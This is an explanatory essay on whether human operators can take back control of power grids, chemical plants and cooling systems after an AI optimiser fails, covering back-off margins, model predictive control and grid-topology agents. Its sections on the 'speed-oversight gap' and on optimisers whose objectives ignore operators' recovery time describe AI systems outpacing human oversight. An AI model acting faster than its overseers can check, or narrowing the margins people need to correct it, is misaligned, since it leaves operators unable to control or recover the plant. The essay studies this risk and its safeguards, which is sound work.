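# The argument that people cannot take over infrastructure optimised by AI

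## The argument, its premises and the control-room terms it uses

Software continually adjusts power grids, chemical plants and large cooling systems, setting which machines run, how hard, and at what temperature or pressure. Some owners now give part of that job to AI, which can find cheaper ways to run a plant than people or older programs can. The worry is that people may be unable to take the job back if the AI fails or someone switches it off. An AI that optimises a plant tends to leave it close to its physical limits, in an arrangement none of the staff chose, and trouble may then develop faster than people can work out what to do.

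In an example with illustrative figures, the operators of a data centre's cooling plant kept the server hall at 22 °C for years, with four chillers sharing the load. The servers shut themselves down if the air reaches 32 °C. Then the company installed an AI optimiser, which saves electricity by letting the hall sit at 28 °C and running two chillers near full capacity. It turns on the other two for short periods, depending on the weather, the power price and the server load. One hot afternoon, just as a large computing job starts, the computer that hosts the optimiser crashes. Simple controllers keep holding the last values they received, but two chillers cannot remove the extra heat, and the hall warms by half a degree a minute.

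At that rate the operators have 8 minutes before the servers shut down, compared with 20 if the temperature had started at 22 °C. In the old arrangement they knew the plant well and needed about 10 minutes to notice the warming, turn up the four running chillers and feel the effect. Now they must first find out why two chillers are off, whether they can safely start them, and which valves the optimiser left closed. The cooling therefore arrives after 15 minutes, 7 minutes after the servers have shut down.

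### The layers of control

The lowest layer of any such plant is the field equipment, which includes sensors, pumps, valves, motors and switches. Conventional automation sits directly above it and consists of fixed-rule controllers. Like a thermostat, each controller compares a measurement with a target and adjusts a valve or a motor to close the gap. These controllers can run without anything above them. The next layer is the optimiser, which may be AI or an older kind of mathematical program. It usually sets the targets and selects the equipment to improve cost, output or energy use, and doesn't control the valves directly. A separate protection system, with its own sensors and wiring, trips or shuts down plant when a limit is reached. The operators monitor all of this from a control room and are responsible for the result.

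Engineers often number the layers by the Purdue model, which runs from field devices at Level 0, through local controllers and supervisory systems, to the business network at Levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other security agencies, uses the model to show where AI fits. Predictive models mostly work at Levels 0 to 3, where they spot faults, forecast maintenance and recommend actions. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mostly stay on the business side. An AI optimiser like the one in the data centre belongs at Level 2 or 3 and sends its choices to the controllers at Level 1.

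The cooling plant also supplies an example for each of the other terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | The target value a controller holds, such as a temperature, pressure or voltage | 28 °C in the hall |
| Configuration | Which equipment runs and how it connects, such as the switch positions in a grid | Two chillers on, two off, some valves closed |
| Operating limit | A value the plant must not cross if equipment and people are to stay safe | 32 °C |
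| Margin | The distance between the present state and the nearest operating limit | 4 °C, once 10 °C |
| Back-off | The margin people leave on purpose between a setpoint and a limit, to absorb fluctuations | The 10 °C the operators used to keep |
| Takeover | People assuming the decisions the AI was making, whether planned or abrupt | The operators choosing chillers again after the crash |
| Time available | How long the plant stays within its limits after AI control ends, if nobody acts | 8 minutes |
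| Time needed | How long operators take to notice, understand, decide and act effectively | 15 minutes |
| Base state | A setpoint and configuration that operators know and can hold without the AI | 22 °C on four chillers |
| Human-recoverable envelope | The set of states from which operators, with their real delays and information, can keep the plant safe and return it to a base state | Includes the old 22 °C state, excludes the 28 °C one |

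### The five premises

1. Optimisation moves operation nearer to the operating limits.
2. It does so through setpoints and configurations that no operator chose or understands.
3. Running nearer the limits shortens the time available, and the unfamiliar arrangement lengthens the time needed, until the time needed exceeds the time available.
4. AI control can end abruptly.
5. Nothing else brings the plant to an acceptable state.

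Conclusion: losing the AI causes damage or long outages that people cannot prevent.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is a claim about quantities. *A*(*x*) is the time available when the plant is in state *x*, and *N*(*x*) is the time needed. People fail when *N*(*x*) > *A*(*x*). A thin margin can cause this even in a configuration the operators know well, and so can a baffling configuration with a fairly comfortable margin. The data centre had both a thin margin and a baffling configuration.

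Abruptness matters because an optimiser that gets some warning can return the plant to a base state, which the operators know, before handing over. Premise 5 depends on what counts as "acceptable". A protection system that trips the plant may prevent an explosion but cause an outage by doing so. At a plasticiser factory the outage means a day's lost production, but on a grid that feeds hospitals it is a large part of the harm.

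The argument applies even to an ordinary optimiser and does not require an AI that seeks power or resists its own shutdown, the danger on which much writing about AI safety concentrates. The optimiser looks for the state with the lowest cost *C*(*x*) within the operating limits, and does not take *N*(*x*) or *A*(*x*) into account. If 28 °C has a slightly lower cost than 27 °C, it chooses 28 °C, whatever that does to the operators' chances of taking over. It can stop the instant someone presses the button, and the plant is then in trouble because the optimiser has stopped. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, August 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, calls the general pattern alignment failure, in which a system pursues its specified objective in a way that violates what the infrastructure's operators intended.

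### The opposing view, and who holds what

The opposing view is that owners can confine the AI to states people can recover from. They add *N*(*x*) ≤ *A*(*x*) to the optimiser's limits, and the AI then looks for the cheapest state that still leaves the operators enough time. If the AI in the cooling plant must keep the familiar four-chiller configuration, the operators need 10 minutes. At half a degree a minute, that requires 5 °C of margin, so the hall can run at 27 °C. The company keeps five of the six degrees it gained but gives up whatever it saved by idling two chillers. On this view, a plant that people cannot take over is an avoidable design error. This assumes that someone can estimate both times for each state, and that the rule stays in force once it starts to cost money.

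The parts of the argument come from different sources. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the skills operators need when it fails. A 1998 report on air traffic control by the US National Research Council contrasted the shrinking time for recovery with the growing need for it. In their 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need in an outage, that decisions nobody can explain lengthen recovery, and that problems can escalate before operators notice them when AI has direct control. Their list of risks omits premise 1, and they say little about AI running a plant closer to its limits.

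The same agencies also hold the opposing view. They ask owners to build in a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control, keep a record of a known good state, set thresholds at which the plant drops back to its non-AI systems, and limit how much AI controls without a human in the loop. This advice is voluntary and rests on expert judgement, not on timed tests of control-room crews.

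Thapa and colleagues are also on both sides. They study frontier AI (large general-purpose models and the agents people build on them) in energy, water, transport, health care and other critical services. They sorted 226 sources by how each risk works. One of their categories, control authority, covers the difference between having the right to override a system and being able to do it in time. It includes a "speed-oversight gap", in which an AI can act too fast for the people who should monitor, check and approve its actions, so that some go unseen or become irreversible before anyone intervenes.

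The speed-oversight gap means that people cannot stop a running AI soon enough, which differs from premise 3, that people cannot replace an AI that has stopped. Both problems can occur in one incident if an AI puts the plant in a bad state within seconds and the operators then switch the AI off and have to run the plant from there. In their survey, Thapa and colleagues propose a measure that comes closer to the time needed. They want to judge safeguards by "detection-to-containment latency", the time from the start of unsafe AI behaviour until someone has contained it, fallen back safely or handed over authority. This includes the time spent validating the alert, interpreting it, escalating, getting approval, acting and confirming that the action worked. Evaluations that score only how accurately a detector raises the alarm omit most of this time.

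The survey offers modest evidence for the argument. For the speed-oversight gap it cites an industry taxonomy of risks, a paper on military cyber agents and an article on extreme AI risks, none of which reports measurements from a control room. It focuses on security, so it covers accidents only where they relate to misuse, compromise or loss of control. Many plant optimisers are narrow models that fall outside its definition of frontier AI. Thapa and colleagues describe the evidence on failures that spread from one system to another as sparse. They recommend "bounded deployment", in which the AI has limited permissions, its actions are reversible and a human approves the risky ones. They cite the CISA guidance on the need for safe fallback, so the agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

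Both sides draw on work by the same authors, and they disagree less than it first appears. Hardly anyone denies that a badly confined optimiser could leave operators unable to take over. People differ over whether confinement will hold in real plants under commercial pressure, and over what would count as proof. One proposal would have each site show that it can run for 72 hours without AI.

### How much AI operates in 2026

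At the end of 2026 AI mostly advises the people who run infrastructure. In a few places it acts by itself.

American utilities are largely at the advisory stage. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that they use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but hold back where its outputs are uneven or nobody can audit them. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Operators taking over from an AI system would want that record. In T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption*, Mike Kerrigan of Southern Company expects utilities to embrace AI more where it makes employees better at their work than where it replaces them.

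On September 17th, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations, citing a "growing dependency". Utilities will also have to report on their AI twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists predictions of outages and electricity use, analysis of drone images of vegetation, inspections, customer service, and finding room on the grid for large new customers. None of these uses controls the network from minute to minute.

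Grid operators elsewhere in the country are testing AI on work further from the control desk, or are only beginning to bring it there. ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new connections (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*). The US Department of Energy's work is closer to the control desk, as it has funded tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

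The German chemical company Evonik uses AI to advise plant operators. At its sites in Marl and Antwerp, AI models trained on more than a million simulated operating scenarios recommend an efficient operating point within seconds, and the operator decides whether to use it. In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6 per cent. Part of the gain comes from reducing the margins that such plants traditionally keep, though these margins protect product quality, and a batch out of specification is much less serious than a burst vessel. An operator who accepts nearly every recommendation will bring the plant to the same operating state as an AI in direct control. But a person has approved each change, and the plant does not lose a stream of commands when the model fails.

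China has gone further towards direct operation. In July the Yalong River Hydropower Development Company launched an AI platform for a 10-gigawatt base of hydro, wind and solar plants in Sichuan. According to People's Daily Online's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026), the platform handles forecasting, dispatch (deciding which plants generate, and how much), monitoring and market trading. The company describes only one task in detail, forecasting the water flowing into its reservoirs and planning around it, which now takes about 10 minutes instead of one to two hours. It is unclear how often a dispatcher still approves the schedule. China's virtual power plants, which pool car batteries and other small resources, could adjust up to 20.4 gigawatts at the end of June. A supervisor at the electric-vehicle arm of State Grid Sichuan expects AI to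 set the charging schedules once the cars are connected, within conditions that their owners choose. The 20.4 gigawatts is an upper limit on what AI might control through these plants and gives little indication of how much it controls now.

The clearest cases of AI control come from chemical plants. The Japanese firms Yokogawa and JSR let a learning controller run one unit for 35 days in a field test, and ENEOS Materials later put the method into regular use, with the protection systems still in place. In June 2026 Honeywell announced a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, where AI agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. The account of this pilot in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) comes from the companies themselves. Honeywell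 also promises that the system will let less experienced operators run plants as veterans would, which it says will help with a wave of retirements. If the agents stop, those less experienced operators will have to take over, and they will probably need longer than veterans did.

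## Why optimisation moves a plant towards its limits

Suppose a plant makes *x* tonnes an hour of one product and *y* of another, and earns $300 a tonne on the first and $200 a tonne on the second. The boilers supply enough steam for *x* + *y* to reach 10, and the cooling system can handle 2*x* + *y* up to 16. For years the operators made 4 tonnes of each an hour, which earned $2,000 and left a fifth of the steam and a quarter of the cooling unused. An optimiser with the same two limits would choose *x* = 6 and *y* = 4, which earns $2,600 an hour and leaves no steam or cooling to spare.

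While the plant has both steam and cooling to spare, making another tonne of either product adds profit, so the most profitable operating point cannot leave both spare. Once the steam runs out, the plant can still gain $100 by making one more tonne of the first product and one fewer of the second, until the cooling runs out too. After that, each extra tonne of the first product means making two fewer tonnes of the second, which reduces profit by $100, so the optimiser stops. By then it has used all the spare steam and cooling, which were the plant's margins, to increase profit.

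Profit can peak before the plant reaches a limit. If prices fall as the plant sells more, the hourly profit in hundreds of dollars might be 8*x* − *x*² + 6*y* − *y*². This peaks at *x* = 4 and *y* = 3, where the plant uses 7 of its 10 units of steam and 11 of its 16 units of cooling. The optimiser stops there, so the plant keeps a comfortable margin even though nobody required one.

Engineers call a limit an active constraint when the most profitable operation holds the plant at that limit. The active constraints change with prices and disturbances. Skogestad (2026) writes in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* that keeping the plant at its active constraints is usually what matters most for economic operation. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, call it well known that the best operating point of a typical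 process unit often lies where several limits meet. Both statements are specialists' generalisations, and neither is backed by a count of plants. In a simulated plant in *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes* (2021), the best operating point lies on a production limit when one outside disturbance is high, but on no limit when that disturbance is low.

### A simulated cooling plant

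Training tasks from DeepMind, whose software has also been used in cooling Google's data centres, show the same effect in a learning system. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator of a large chilled-water plant in which AI agents learn by trial and error. In one of the easy tasks, the agent chooses only the temperature at which water leaves the chillers, from 40 to 75 °F (about 4 to 24 °C), and the best policy is always to choose the highest.

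The reward is 1/(*W*/*α* + 1), where *W* is the power the plant draws and *α* is a scaling constant. It rises whenever power falls, and chillers use less power when they don't have to make the water so cold, so the agent is rewarded for keeping the water warmer. Two of the three learning algorithms found the best policy, and the third settled on a worse one. In an even simpler task, the agent chooses only how many chillers to run, with no limits on temperature, and the best policy is to run none.

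The 75 °F setpoint is the end of the range the agent may choose from. Nothing breaks there, and the task sets no limit on the temperature of the water that reaches the building. The result therefore shows how a reward for saving power pushes a setpoint to the end of its range, but not how close a real cooling plant would run to a dangerous temperature. The harder tasks do limit the supply temperature, and the simulation ends if the agent breaks that limit. For the same power use, though, the agent earns the same reward whether it stays barely or well inside the limit.

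Saving energy can also mean running more equipment. In the simulator and the real facility that Chervonyi and colleagues compared it with, one chiller uses the least power at low loads, but two use less than one at high loads. On a hot day, the option that uses the least power may therefore leave more cooling in reserve than a single chiller would. In the first data-centre example, the optimiser idled two of four chillers, but with different efficiency curves it could have kept all four running.

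### Back-off and the business case for steadier control

Plants can't run exactly at a limit, because temperatures, pressures and flows fluctuate. They have to keep a margin, which costs money. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025), a paper on antibody production, recommends a margin because unmeasured disturbances will otherwise push the process over its limit. The margin also keeps the product from reaching its best quality.

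The usual way to recover some of that money is to reduce the fluctuations, then move the average closer to the limit. *Where to Find Payback for Advanced Control*, a consultant's article in Control Global, gives the example of a furnace that heats the feed to a reactor. A hotter feed improves the reaction, but the furnace tubes can only withstand a certain temperature, so the setpoint has to stay a safe distance below it. If a better controller halves the swings in temperature, the operators can raise the setpoint.

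Most of the money comes from the shift in the setpoint. Qin and Badgwell trace this argument to the engineers who published the first industrial applications in the 1970s. Those engineers held that smoother control brings little benefit by itself, and that it pays because it allows the setpoint to be moved closer to a limit. One of their early projects, on a refinery distillation column, earned $150,000 a year by increasing the flow of the lighter product.

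In a worked example, the operating limit is 100 and an AI keeps the value's standard deviation, a measure of how widely it fluctuates, at 0.5. The owner wants a back-off of three standard deviations, so the AI's setpoint is 98.5. Then the AI stops, and the standard deviation rises to 2 under manual control. The share of time the value spends above the limit is 1 − Φ((*L* − *s*)/*σ*), where *L* is the limit, *s* the setpoint, *σ* the standard deviation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution.

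| Control | Standard deviation | Setpoint | Back-off in standard deviations | Time above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.5 | 98.5 | 3 | 0.13%, about 2 minutes a day |
| Manual, same setpoint | 2 | 98.5 | 0.75 | 23%, over 5 hours a day |
| Manual, lower setpoint | 2 | 94 | 3 | 0.13%, about 2 minutes a day |

The margin of 1.5 was ample for the AI but is far too small for the operators, even though the plant and its limit are the same. If they could fall back on conventional automation with a standard deviation of 1, the value would be over the limit about 7 per cent of the time. To match the AI's level of risk by hand, they have to lower the setpoint by 4.5 units, to 94, and lose the benefit of the higher setpoint.

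The calculation assumes that fluctuations follow a normal distribution around the setpoint and that nobody changes the setpoint. Real disturbances are often sudden, such as a pump trip or the arrival of a batch of poor feedstock, which makes large swings more common than a normal distribution predicts. The 23 per cent is also a long-run average. In the first minutes after the AI stops, the value is still close to 98.5, and the wider swings take time to build up. An operator who lowers the setpoint promptly may prevent the value from crossing the limit at all.

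In *Sensitivity-based dynamic performance assessment for model predictive control with Gaussian noise*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2022) tested the three-deviation rule on a simulated chemical reactor. Its cheapest operating point lay exactly on the lower limits for temperature and concentration. When they moved both limits inward by three standard deviations, the reactor broke the original limits 0.10 and 0.20 per cent of the time, against an expected 0.125 per cent. This back-off raised the cost by 0.5 per cent. A second controller let the temperature fluctuate more, so it needed a back-off of 4.3 degrees instead of 2.5, which raised the cost by about 0.9 per cent. With a different temperature limit, the second controller was cheaper, so cost does not depend on steadiness alone. The simulated noise was normally distributed by design, so the test confirms the arithmetic but does not show how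 well the assumption of normal noise fits a real reactor.

Software can also choose the size of the back-off. *MPC Controller Tuning using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2020) describes a search algorithm that does this for the hot- and chilled-water tanks of a central heating and cooling plant, where the back-off is a reserve of between zero and half of a tank's capacity. A large reserve wastes storage that could have cut the energy bill, while a small one makes the tanks break their limits more often when demand differs from the forecast. The algorithm looks for the reserve with the lowest annual cost. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Central HVAC Plants* (2020), a controller that allows for uncertain demand kept the tanks within their limits more reliably with no reserve than a simpler controller did with a 10 per cent reserve.

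Better control therefore gives an owner a good reason to reduce back-off, and the plant may be just as safe as before while the controller is running. But the remaining reserve is sized for that controller's forecasts and reactions, and people who forecast less well and react more slowly would need a bigger one.

### The precedent of model predictive control

Refineries have worked close to their limits in this way for decades, using model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a mathematical model of the plant to forecast how temperatures, flows and product qualities will respond to its adjustments. It calculates the best series of adjustments over the coming minutes or hours, makes only the first one, then takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. In the arrangement that Qin and Badgwell describe, one optimiser sets targets for the whole plant each day and others refine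 them for each unit every hour. MPC moves the unit towards those targets every minute, and conventional automation controls the valves from second to second.

Engineers at Shell first applied their version in 1973. By 1999 the vendors in Qin and Badgwell's survey had reported more than 4,600 applications, over twice as many as in the previous survey five years earlier. Of the applications they classified, 67 per cent were in refining. Each vendor decided what to count as an application. Some applications controlled a single variable, while the largest, at an olefins plant, adjusted 283 inputs to control 603 outputs.

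Premise 1 is close to what vendors advertise. The Oil & Gas Journal article *Best practices improve control system performance* attributes the financial benefit of MPC to keeping a process at its constraints. Owners report more output, better yields and lower energy use, and most recover the cost within months. Evonik likewise uses AI to trim its margins.

MPC is also often out of service. The same article cites a survey by Shell in which advanced controllers were in use 86 per cent of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants that found 77 per cent. At the lower figure, a controller is off for 84 days a year. The article estimates that a quarter of applications fail within months of starting up, and another 40 per cent within about three years because of poor support. These figures may be too pessimistic, because the article uses them to introduce a case study of maintenance software.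 It is also probably about twenty years old, since it calls Qin and Badgwell's survey recent. Higher figures are possible. In 2012 the Norwegian oil company Statoil listed a service factor of at least 99 per cent as the normal state of a finished project, though this was a goal, not an average across its plants.

MPC controllers are mostly switched off for mundane reasons. Control Global describes one that started in 2001 on the crude unit of the Mandan refinery in North Dakota. It ran for about a year, until changes to the distillation section made its models inaccurate and the operators turned most of it off. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) reports that an operator who doesn't understand what a controller is doing may also turn it off and leave it off for the rest of the shift. The paper advises against putting a whole process under one large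 controller, because if that controller fails, none of the process's variables are under MPC. With several smaller controllers, most of the process stays under control if one fails. Some products switch themselves off. One that Qin and Badgwell surveyed does so when its planned adjustments would end too far from the target.

Once MPC is off, the conventional controllers below it keep working and the operators choose the setpoints again, tending towards cautious ones. In a 2024 article, McBul, of OQ Specialty Chemicals in Oman, writes that operators keep a "comfort zone" away from the limits because of variability. They may also do this while MPC is running. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, operators have commonly "pinched in" the limits set in MPC, so that it can't run the plant as close to the real limits and earns very little.

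This history supports premise 1 and, to a lesser degree, premise 4, since plants do lose their optimisers. But it counts against the argument's conclusion. Refineries handle flammable material under pressure and have run near their limits for decades, yet the usual complaint when MPC stops is about lost profit. This evidence is limited, though, because operators chose many of the switch-offs, presumably when the plant was steady, and many operators had run the same units by hand before MPC arrived. Many of the limits also concern product quality or compressor capacity, where a brief violation is tolerable. Finally, time in service doesn't measure how often a limit was crossed in the hour after a controller stopped.

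### How organisations use up their margins

Plants can move towards their limits without any optimising software. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described work as bounded by bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job. People try many small variations in how they work and keep those that save money or effort, so the work drifts away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. Where a plant has several layers of protection, someone can weaken one without any visible effect, and the drift goes unnoticed. Rasmussen thought this explained disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl better than a coincidence of unrelated errors did.

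David Woods, an American researcher who studies how people work with complex machines, makes a related claim that he calls the law of stretched systems. He argues that every system operates at the edge of its capacity, and that when an improvement creates slack, the people in charge soon use it to do more or to work faster. "Squeeze the variance and shift the mean" is an almost literal example, because the better controller creates a safety margin and the owner uses it to increase output.

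Rasmussen and Woods offer explanatory models based on accidents and case studies, and neither gives a rate at which margins shrink. The pinched-in limits at refineries are a partial counterexample, because staff there restored margins that the software had removed, at some cost to the company. Drift can also be much slower than optimisation, which matters for takeover. An organisation may take years to approach an unwritten boundary, and its staff gain experience on the way. An optimiser can reach a written limit in an afternoon. It will stay within that limit if the model is right, but operators have much less time to learn how the plant behaves there.

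### When an optimiser widens the margins

Some AI systems are instead designed to keep a plant or network away from its limits. On a power grid the critical margin is often the spare capacity of the most heavily loaded line, because a line that carries too much current for too long disconnects and its load shifts to other lines. Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, trained an agent to reroute power by changing the connections inside substations, and rewarded it for keeping lines lightly loaded. They tested it on a small simulated grid with 1,000 week-long scenarios of supply and demand. The grid got through 297 of them with no action. The agent got through 965, although it had between 14 and 40 attempts at each and needed to succeed only once.

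This optimiser moves the grid away from its limits, because its reward measures spare capacity. Conventional objectives can also keep a plant away from its limits. In another of their tests, Liu and colleagues added a penalty that grows steeply as the reactor approaches a limit. The optimum then lay inside the limits, with the temperature almost 16 degrees from the nearest one.

However, the grid agent acts only when the most heavily loaded line passes 95 per cent of its capacity, so it helps a grid that is already near a limit but doesn't keep it far from one in normal times. All the overloads in the test came from a single line, and Subramanian and colleagues point out that a real operator would have to ask whether to invest in the network or whether switching was enough. Woods would expect the owner to rely on the agent instead of building. The grid would then carry more power through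 the same equipment and depend on the agent on busy days.

In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) argue that wind and solar power make flows more variable, and that operators will have to run grids closer to their limits because building in large enough safety margins would cost too much. In response, they developed an agent that acts when a line overloads. It compares switching with redispatch, which means paying some power stations to produce more and others less, and picks whichever reduces the highest line load more. On a simulated grid with 118 substations, the agent kept the power on in 82 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for redispatch alone, and cut the cost of redispatch by 60 per cent.

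An agent meant to widen a margin can also narrow it by mistake. Fuxjäger and colleagues tested switching-only plans against wind that differed from the forecast, either by 10 per cent across the grid or by 25 per cent in opposite directions in the east and west. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion. A small share made the overloads much worse than doing nothing would have, in some cases severely enough to be potentially disastrous.

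AI is only one of several things that bring infrastructure close to its limits, and on grids it may help counter the others. Simple controllers can also bring a plant to its limits. Skogestad writes that academics believed for decades that tracking active constraints required a model of the plant, and he shows that a few fixed-rule controllers with switching logic can do it. His example is a unit that separates oil and gas from a well. The controllers open the feed valve until the well pressure falls to its minimum of 170 bar or the compressor reaches full speed, and they adapt without an operator's help when the bottleneck moves. At a plant like that, conventional automation would keep the process at its limit after an AI optimiser had stopped.

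Premise 1 therefore holds when profit keeps rising as the plant approaches a limit and nothing in the objective rewards distance from that limit. Both conditions are common in refining and chemicals, where they held under MPC long before AI. An AI controller adds to this mainly if it holds the plant steadier than MPC can, which justifies a still smaller back-off, or if it brings the same practice to plants whose owners never paid for an MPC model. In both cases the owner decides what the objective rewards, and could reward extra margin by adding a term to the objective, as Liu and colleagues did.

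## Setpoints and configurations that no operator chose

An optimiser can often reach a plant's limits in several ways, and it may pick one that none of the staff would have picked. For example, the AI that runs cooling in Google's data centres has made some choices that surprised the operators. According to premise 2, people then inherit setpoints and configurations that they neither chose nor understand. This claim can mean three different things.

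A state is *unfamiliar* if the operators have never seen the plant in it. It is *unexplained* if they don't know why the optimiser chose it. It is *unmanageable* if they could not keep the plant safe in it, or move the plant to a safer state in time, even if they knew the reason. The argument works only if people would have to take over plants in unmanageable states, but most of the evidence for premise 2 is about unfamiliar and unexplained ones.

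Suppose the optimiser in the cooling plant runs its baffling two-chiller configuration but keeps the hall at 22 °C. If it crashes, the operators still need 15 minutes to understand what is happening. The hall warms by half a degree a minute, so they have 20 minutes before it reaches 32 °C, and the arrangement is odd but harmless. Now suppose all four chillers are running and a heatwave has pushed the hall to 31 °C, as happens every summer. The operators know this state and the reason for it, but if a chiller trips and the hall warms at the same rate, they need 10 minutes and have only 2.

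Some operating states are safe only while something keeps adjusting them. For example, a power line next to a solar farm might run at 98 per cent of its capacity while an AI changes the output of a battery every few seconds as clouds pass. The engineers know what the battery is for, but nobody could make those corrections by hand. If the AI stops, the operators have to reduce the flow on the line before the next large swing in solar output.

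| State | Unfamiliar | Unexplained | Unmanageable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chillers, hall at 22 °C | Yes | Yes | No |
| Four chillers, hall at 31 °C | No | No | Yes |
| Line at 98 per cent, battery adjusting constantly | No | No | Yes, unless operators can cut the flow quickly |

Grid operators sometimes deliberately enter a familiar but risky state. They normally follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to carry its full load after any one component fails. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis on the control rooms of the Dutch grid operator TenneT, reports that operators may temporarily load equipment to between 100 and 120 per cent of what the rule allows. They know why they are doing this and that certain failures during that period could overload the remaining equipment.

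### How many configurations a small grid has

A power grid can be configured in so many ways that an optimiser has a lot of room to find new ones. A substation typically has two busbars, metal bars to which lines, generators and customers connect. Moving one of these elements from one busbar to the other changes the route the power takes. A substation with *k* elements has about 2^(*k*−1) arrangements, because each element can connect to either busbar and swapping the two busbars changes nothing.

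*Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (Ramapuram Matavalam, Guddanti and colleagues, 2021) reports 1,397,519,564 substation arrangements for a test grid with 14 substations, 20 lines, and 16 generators and loads. Each line can also be in or out of service, which multiplies the total by 2^20, to about 1.5 × 10^15 configurations. An operator who looked at one configuration a second would need 46 million years to see them all. Applying the formula for counting arrangements to every substation gives about 4.4 trillion before line states are included, so the published figure presumably leaves some out.

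Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues point out that most of these configurations are useless because they split the grid into islands or have no workable power flow. Operators could already choose any of them before AI arrived, but used very few. With so many configurations, an unrestricted optimiser could easily find a workable one that nobody has seen. How often it would do so depends on its objective and which configurations its designers allow.

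### Measuring distance from the familiar

For a single setpoint, the simplest measure is the distance from past values. If the hall averaged 22 °C over a year of records, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, then 28 °C is 12 standard deviations away. But checking one variable at a time can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. The operators may have seen idle chillers every winter and a full server load every summer, but never both at once.

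For grid configurations, Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, use a measure called topological deviation. In the default configuration, every substation works as a single electrical node. For each substation *i*, *D*ᵢ is 1 if any element is on a different busbar from the default, and 0 otherwise. The deviation of the whole grid is the sum over its *N* substations:

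*D* = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ, where *n* = *N*

If an agent moves one line at one substation and five elements at another, *D* is 2. The agent gets a bonus while *D* is 0, a small penalty while *D* is above 0 but no higher than a threshold, and a larger penalty above that. A separate penalty depends on the number of switching actions so far in a fixed period, such as an hour or a day. It is zero if there has been no switching, and rises to a small penalty and then a large one as the number grows. A third reward is for spare capacity on the lines. Lautenbacher and colleagues gave the three objectives weights that add up to 1, and trained a set of agents with different weights.

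The agents were tested on a simulated grid with five substations, in week-long scenarios divided into five-minute steps. In some tests an adversary disconnected lines at random. The table compares how much of the week the grid survived, on average, under these agents and under one that had learned only to keep lines lightly loaded.

| Random line outages | Agent with all three objectives | Agent with line loading only |
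|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Up to two a day | 97.7% | 58.6% |
| Up to four a day | 90.3% | 66.5% |

Staying near the default therefore didn't make the grid less reliable in this test, and may have made it more reliable. But the evidence is thin. Lautenbacher and colleagues tested on only two scenarios. They also picked the longest-surviving agent from each set, which gave the three-objective approach more chances to do well. And the agent trained on line loading alone survived longer with four outages a day than with two, which suggests the results are quite noisy.

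The two penalties can also work against each other. An agent that switches less often may leave the grid away from its default for longer, because returning to the default also takes switching. Operators then have more time to learn the configuration, but a crash at a random moment is more likely to leave them with an altered grid.

Topological deviation is a rough measure of how unfamiliar a configuration would be to operators. It counts a substation once whether the agent has moved one element there or all of them, and it weights minor and major substations equally. It also treats every departure from the default as unfamiliar, though operators may have used some alternatives for years. A log of the hours each crew has spent operating in each configuration would measure familiarity more directly.

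### Agents that stay close to the default

Designers can also set a hard limit on how far an agent may depart from a reference configuration. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2025) applied such a limit to a model of a TenneT grid with 1,659 substations and 1,338 lines. The agents could choose from about 100,000 predefined configurations, none of which changed more than three substations from the reference. Each agent proposed a configuration for every hour of a day. A planning step then searched for the best plan with one change, two changes and so on, so that an operator could weigh lower line loads against more switching.

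One of the agents received a reward of 0.15*R*₁ + 0.7*R*₂ + 0.15*R*₃. *R*₁ rises as the highest line load under the N-1 rule falls. *R*₂ is the number of consecutive later hours in which the same configuration would still satisfy that rule, and *R*₃ rewards low loads during those hours. Most of the weight is on *R*₂, so the agent tends to choose configurations that would stay secure for hours without further changes. This reward directly addresses states that are safe only while adjustments continue, at least when the forecast is right. The study used recorded supply and demand, which are more accurate than any forecast.

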